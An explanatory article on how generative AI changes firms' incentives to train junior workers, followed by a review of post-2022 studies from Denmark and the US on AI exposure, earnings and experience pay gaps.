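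In the later version of *Training in the Age of AI*, AI's effect on training depends on the *expertise leverage ratio*, which is a fully trained worker's output divided by that of a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI. If the ratio is above Euler's number (about 2.72), training is at least as profitable as before AI and its length stays fixed. Below that, the firm has less knowledge left to sell, training gets shorter, and further progress in AI could end it.

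A simplified calculation shows where this number comes from. Let *X* be an expert's yearly output, *T* the years of training, and *r* the rate at which both sides discount future income. The junior hands over everything they produce during training but can leave at any time and earn a living from what they have already learned. To keep the junior, the firm has to teach slowly enough that the junior's output is never more than

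*X* × exp(−*r* × years of training left)

The value of all this work to the firm, at the start of training, is

*X* × *T* × exp(−*rT*)

This is largest when *T* = 1/*r*. The junior then starts at *X*/2.72, or 37% of an expert's output. AI affects the bargain only if it can do more than that on its own, in which case the firm must start the junior at a higher level and has less left to teach. The table assumes a discount rate of 20% a year.

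| Expertise leverage ratio | Years of training | Firm's return, in years of an expert's output | Value to the junior, as a share of an expert's future income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.72 or more | 5.0 | 1.84 | 37% |
| 2.0 | 3.5 | 1.73 | 50% |
| 1.5 | 2.0 | 1.35 | 67% |
| 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.76 | 83% |

As AI raises novices' output, juniors who still get a place do better because they reach full pay sooner, but the firm earns less. If teaching also takes up the equivalent of one year of an expert's output, the firm stops training when the ratio of expert to novice output falls below about 1.3, and would-be juniors get nothing. The firm can make up its loss if AI raises experts' output too. At a ratio of 1.5, it would earn as much as before AI if experts had become 36% more productive.

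Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species* (2026) applies the model to a law firm. With AI, junior associates start on more advanced work and bill more for it, but they finish training sooner, so partners may earn less from them in total.

The model fits long apprenticeships like this one better than call centre work, where people learn most of the job in months. AI can also make training cheaper, since new support agents learn the job much faster with an AI assistant.

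### Who pays if firms train fewer experts

A firm that stops training can still hire experts trained elsewhere, but if most firms stop, experts become scarce. In the call centre, rivals would then bid an expert's pay up from $30 an hour towards $36. Existing experts would gain at their employers' expense, and clients might eventually pay more. People who never get the chance to learn would lose the most. Someone who stays in a shop at $17 an hour instead of becoming an expert at $30 loses $13 an hour, possibly for a whole career.

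The shortage would matter much less if AI had learned to handle the hard cases by then. Otherwise, the damage could spread well beyond the firms that stopped training. In Ide's *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025), technology affects long-run growth by changing which experts novices learn from. Rayo warns in Kellogg Insight that society could start to lose knowledge instead of accumulating it.

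Taxpayers could help pay for junior training. Singapore refunds firms up to 90% of wage costs when they provide certified training, according to Silicon Continent. Competing firms could also share the cost through a joint scheme. Rayo considers it more reasonable for universities to teach students enough to start work with skills above AI's level, though students or taxpayers would then pay for training that juniors used to get at work.

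Trainees could instead agree to stay on at lower pay after their training. The call centre would have to pay a new expert $24 an hour instead of $30 to recover its $24,000 in one year. A contract that stops the expert from leaving would protect the firm from poaching, but it would also remove the outside offers that usually raise an expert's pay.

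## What has happened to pay since 2022

ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so by late 2026 economists had up to four years of pay records since its release. Some found that pay rose in jobs where AI is useful, some found that it fell, and the most detailed study of people who use AI found almost no change. Most of this research is about average pay. Only a few results bear on whether the pay gap between beginners and veterans in the same job has narrowed, as the experiments suggest it might.

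### Danish chatbot users

In late 2024, Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed about 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces, in 11 occupations including customer support, software development and teaching. They asked each worker about chatbot use, then linked the answers to official monthly records of that person's earnings, hours and occupation through December 2024.

Humlum and Vestergaard found no effect of chatbot use on earnings or hours, and they could rule out an average effect of more than 2%. Users whose employers encouraged chatbot use earned about 9% more than similar workers who neither used chatbots nor had such an employer, and other users earned about 4% more. But both groups were already ahead by that much before ChatGPT existed, and the study adjusted for this.

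They found no significant effect in any of the 11 occupations, though the estimates for single occupations are much less precise. They also found none among people who used a chatbot every day, people who reported saving over an hour on each day of use, or people whose employers provided training and a company chatbot.

Most chatbot users had not saved much time, so employers had little gain to pass on as higher pay. On average, users reported saving about 3% of their working hours, whereas the AI assistant in the call-centre study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues raised output by 15%. If employers had paid for all of the saved time, earnings would have risen by about 3%, which the estimates rule out. A rise of 1.5%, equal to half the time saved, would be within the margin of error, so the average result alone doesn't prove that workers got nothing. The workers' own answers are stronger evidence,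 because 97.7% of chatbot users said that chatbots had not affected their earnings, and the average reported effect was below 0.5% in every occupation.

Most AI users who saved time put some of it into other job tasks, and fewer than 10% of them took more breaks or leisure. Their employers may have benefited from the extra work, but Humlum and Vestergaard could not check because they had company accounts only up to 2022.

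An earlier version of the study, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025), used data to June 2024 and estimated that only 3% to 7% of productivity gains turned into higher earnings. The abstract and introduction of the 2026 version give no such figure. In the call centre, where the AI tool makes a novice's work 25% more valuable, passing on 3% to 7% of that gain would raise pay by 15 to 35 cents an hour. The estimate relies on workers' own reports of how much time they saved. If they overestimated, as the programmers in METR's first trial did, the share of the gains that reached them was larger than estimated.

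Employers that encouraged chatbots did not cut back on young workers either. Between October 2022 and December 2024, the share of workers aged 22 to 25 in the 11 occupations fell by about 0.6 percentage points, from roughly 8%. Humlum and Vestergaard calculate that employers' adoption of chatbots could explain at most 0.14 points of that decline.

### The few who changed occupation

Chatbot users were, however, more likely than non-users to have changed occupation since ChatGPT's release, by roughly 4 extra full-time moves per 100 users. Between November 2022 and December 2024, the earnings of users who switched grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other Danish employees.

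The 12 points probably overstate what chatbots did for them. Most of the other employees had stayed in the same occupation, and people often change jobs because the new one pays more. A fairer comparison would be with people who switched but did not use chatbots. Some users may also have started using a chatbot after the move, to cope with unfamiliar work, as Humlum and Vestergaard acknowledge.

Still, the kinds of jobs they moved into fit the idea that AI helps people enter new work. The link between chatbot use and switching was strongest in IT support and, less clearly, in office work, where people can often choose their own tools. Humlum and Vestergaard found no clear link in customer support, where staff usually have to use the company's systems.

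If chatbots do help people enter better jobs, a worker can earn a lot more even if pay within each job stays the same. For example, a shop worker on $17 an hour who becomes a call-centre novice at $20 earns 18% more. So far, too few people have made such moves to affect the average earnings of Danish chatbot users.

### Occupations that reward experience

Davis compared 205 US occupations in *AI is simultaneously aiding and replacing workers, wage data suggest* (Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, February 2026). He found that wages had grown about equally fast since late 2022 in occupations with high and low AI exposure.

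Davis then took account of each occupation's experience premium, using official estimates of pay for entry-level and experienced workers. The median premium was 40%. It was below 10% for fast-food cooks and above 100% for lawyers and credit analysts.

| Experience premium in the occupation | Change in yearly wage growth for each standard deviation of AI exposure |
|---|---|
| None | −0.28 percentage points |
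| 40% (the median) | −0.05 points (not significant) |
| High (90th percentile) | +0.20 points |

These effects are small. Even in an occupation with a high premium, three years at the faster rate would add about 0.6% to pay.

Davis's explanation is that beginners mostly offer textbook knowledge, which AI can supply, while experienced workers know things AI cannot replicate. AI would then replace beginners and help their senior colleagues. This fits the fall in junior hiring, but it fits the call-centre experiment less well, because the assistant in that experiment was trained on the best agents' chats and seems to have passed on some of what those agents had learned from experience.

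Davis concludes that returns to experience are rising in exposed occupations. The regression does not test this directly, because it tracks the average wage in each occupation, not the gap between experienced workers and beginners. The average can rise without anyone getting a raise if firms employ fewer beginners. If the call centre has 100 beginners on $20 an hour and 20 experienced workers on $30, average pay is $21.67. If it cuts the beginners to 60 and keeps wages the same, the average rises to $22.50, almost 4% more.

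The same thing may have happened in computer systems design. Since late 2022, average weekly pay in that industry has risen by 16.7%, compared with 7.5% nationally, while its employment has fallen by 5%. Some of the pay growth may be actual raises, but some of it probably comes from hiring fewer juniors, which pushes up the average.

### Starting pay for juniors and seniors

The US study by Azar and colleagues comes closer to measuring the gap. Its 2026 estimates show pay falling by 7.5% for juniors and by a statistically insignificant 1.8% for seniors. If the call centre's starting pay changed by the same percentages, a novice would start at $18.50 and an expert at $29.46, and the experience premium would grow from 50% to 59%.

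Firms might have paid new juniors less because they hired different people. In the 2025 version of the study, Azar and colleagues found that exposed firms had begun to hire less educated people for junior and mid-level positions. But in the 2026 version, adjusting for new workers' education, gender and race hardly changed the overall fall in starting pay, and adjusting for experience as well made it only about 6% smaller.

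Seniority in this study means rank, and many older workers are in junior positions, so a wider gap between ranks does not necessarily mean that employers now pay more for experience. But in mid-level positions, starting pay fell mainly among people under 40.

The pay gap among people already in their jobs has probably changed less. When a firm offers newcomers less, it does not usually cut the pay of a junior it hired in 2021. For a while, two juniors who do the same work can be paid differently because they joined in different years.

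### A smaller advantage for graduates

US college graduates' pay advantage over other workers has shrunk since 2022. Using a government survey, the same three economists found that the premium fell from 0.626 in 2022 to 0.575 in 2026, according to Marginal Revolution's *The College Wage Premium in the Generative AI Era*. If these are differences in log wages, the usual measure, graduates went from earning about 87% more than other workers to about 78% more.

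After 2022, wages grew more slowly in occupations with high AI exposure, which employ a disproportionate share of graduates. The economists estimate that this slower growth accounts for about 28% of the fall in the graduate wage premium, enough to lower graduates' relative pay by about 1.4%. They call the estimate noncausal, and the blogger doubts that AI caused the change.

Demand for graduates was weakening well before chatbots. McKay (2025) explains in *What happened to the college wage premium?* that the premium rose substantially in the 1980s and 1990s and then stagnated. The recent fall is much sharper than anything during that stagnation, but some of the causes may be the same.

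The premium mostly compares people in different occupations, such as lawyers and warehouse workers, so it is a poor measure of how narrower skill gaps affect pay within an occupation. It could fall because all lawyers' pay fell relative to other workers' pay, even if the pay gap between junior and senior lawyers widened.

### A study that found higher pay

*The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings* (Chen, Kane and colleagues, 2025) found that earnings rose in exposed occupations. An occupation counted as exposed if the share of its tasks that people had brought to Anthropic's Claude was above the median. The study compared each exposed occupation with a group of less exposed ones whose combined earnings had followed a similar path before ChatGPT. By August 2025, the exposed occupations had gained an average of $89 a week at 2010 prices, and their unemployment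 had hardly changed.

A change in how the survey records very high earnings may explain part of this gain. Until April 2024, the survey listed anyone who earned more than $2,884 a week as earning $2,884. It then replaced this fixed limit with one based on the average pay of the top 3% of earners. Someone who earned $3,200 a week in both 2023 and 2025 could therefore appear to have received a $316 raise. Exposed occupations tend to pay more, so the change probably affected them more. Their recorded earnings rose especially sharply in 2024 and 2025. Chen and colleagues mention the new limit but describe no correction for it.

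They also measured the gain in dollars. If pay rises by 10% everywhere, someone on $1,000 a week gains $40 more than someone on $600. Matching on earlier earnings paths should remove some of this problem, but perhaps not all of it when pay starts to grow faster everywhere.

The study of the college premium used earnings from the same survey but estimated that, by 2026, a fully exposed occupation paid about 8% less than one with no exposure. It covers a later period and may use a different measure of exposure. Still, the conflict between the two results makes the $89 figure weak evidence that AI raised pay.

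Makridis and Johnston found a smaller rise. They compared industries whose mix of occupations made them more exposed to AI in some states than in others. By 2023–2024, each standard deviation of exposure had raised hourly wages by about 1%. Output and employment in these industries had begun to grow faster in 2021, before ChatGPT. Makridis and Johnston credit earlier AI products such as GitHub Copilot, but these were so new in 2021 that something else probably contributed, perhaps the pandemic boom in office work.

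### Why the results differ

The table sets out what each study compared and whose pay it measured.

| Study | Comparison | Pay measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humlum and Vestergaard | Danish chatbot users and non-users in the same occupation | Earnings to December 2024 | No effect; more than 2% ruled out |
| Davis | US occupations with different AI exposure | Average wage in the occupation | No overall effect; slightly faster growth where experience pays well |
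| Azar and colleagues | More and less exposed jobs in the same US firm | Starting pay to June 2026 | Juniors −7.5%; seniors −1.8% (not significant) |
| Marginal Revolution | US graduates and other workers | Wages to 2026 | Graduates' premium down from about 87% to 78% |
| Chen and colleagues | US occupations above and below median exposure | Average weekly earnings to August 2025 | $89 a week higher |
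| Makridis and Johnston | The same US industry in different states | Hourly wages to 2024 | About 1% higher |

Only the Danish study compares people who use AI with people who don't. The US studies compare jobs or industries by AI exposure, so their results also reflect anything else that affected exposed work after 2022, such as higher interest rates. They also include many workers who never used AI. Including those workers makes sense if AI changed pay for a whole occupation, but it dilutes the measured effect if AI changed pay only for its users.

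The Danish comparison has the opposite weakness, because it can miss a change that affects everyone in an occupation. Suppose AI brings so many newcomers into call-centre work that every novice's pay falls by $2 an hour. Novices who use AI and novices who don't both lose $2, so comparing them shows no effect.

Such a comparison can also show a gain that is mostly someone else's loss. Suppose competition pushes the client's price down to $10 a case. A novice with the tool earns $20.67 an hour, as in the earlier example, while a novice at a call centre without it earns $16.67. Both used to earn $20, so the apparent $4 gain from the tool combines a 67-cent raise for the first novice with a $3.33 cut for the second.

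Makridis and Johnston make this criticism of the Danish study. Humlum and Vestergaard have a good reply, at least for Denmark up to 2024. Of the workers who did not use chatbots, 99.5% said chatbots had not affected their earnings. The 11 occupations also kept a steady share, about 20%, of all hours and earnings in Denmark, and a large general fall in their pay would have reduced their share of earnings.

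The criticism matters more in the United States, where Makridis and Johnston found much larger wage effects when they also counted moves between occupations. They conclude that some workers gained by moving into better-paid jobs, as the Danish switchers may have done.

Results also depend on whose pay a study measures. Suppose a firm replaces 15% of its staff in a year and pays the newcomers 10% less than the people they replace. Starting pay falls by 10%, but the firm's average pay falls by only 1.5%. This could explain much of why Azar and colleagues found that starting pay fell more than the wages of everyone in the job. Base pay also changed little in the ADP payroll records, which include existing staff.

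The Danish records end in December 2024, before AI agents came into wide use. If pay in exposed Danish jobs has since fallen behind, as US starting pay did, the records would not show it.

Denmark's unions are a less convincing explanation for the flat pay there. Makridis and Johnston point out that collective bargaining covers about 82% of Danish workers, compared with around 12% in the United States. But Danish agreements often let firms and their employees set pay, including for nearly all the software developers they cover, and Humlum and Vestergaard found no effect on developers' earnings either. Teachers are an exception among the 11 occupations because their pay is mostly set centrally.

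### Pay gaps within an occupation

There is less evidence on pay gaps within an occupation than on average pay, and it is mixed. Azar and colleagues' results for starting pay imply a wider gap between junior and senior positions in exposed jobs. Makridis and Johnston found that each standard deviation of exposure raised wages by 1.4% for workers aged 22 to 30 and by 0.95% for those aged 31 to 65, which suggests a slightly narrower gap. A difference that small would reduce the call centre's experience premium from 50% to just over 49%.

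Both results could be right, since one compares ranks and the other ages. They also cover different years, and young people who already had a job in 2024 may have done better than those who started in a junior position in 2026. But the US figures for 2026 are more relevant to current AI tools, and they don't show the gap closing for new hires.

The main Danish results do not separate workers by experience, so beginners could have gained a little and veterans lost a little even though the average effect was near zero. Large gains and losses are unlikely, because so few users reported any change in their earnings.

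None of these studies measured how much each worker produces. Rank, age and experience are rough substitutes for skill, and two novices hired on the same day can differ a lot in skill. In the call-centre study, the AI assistant helped weaker agents more than stronger ones, but pay records sorted by rank or age cannot show whether the pay gap between those two groups narrowed. To find out, researchers would need data on the same people's output and pay before and after their employer introduced AI.
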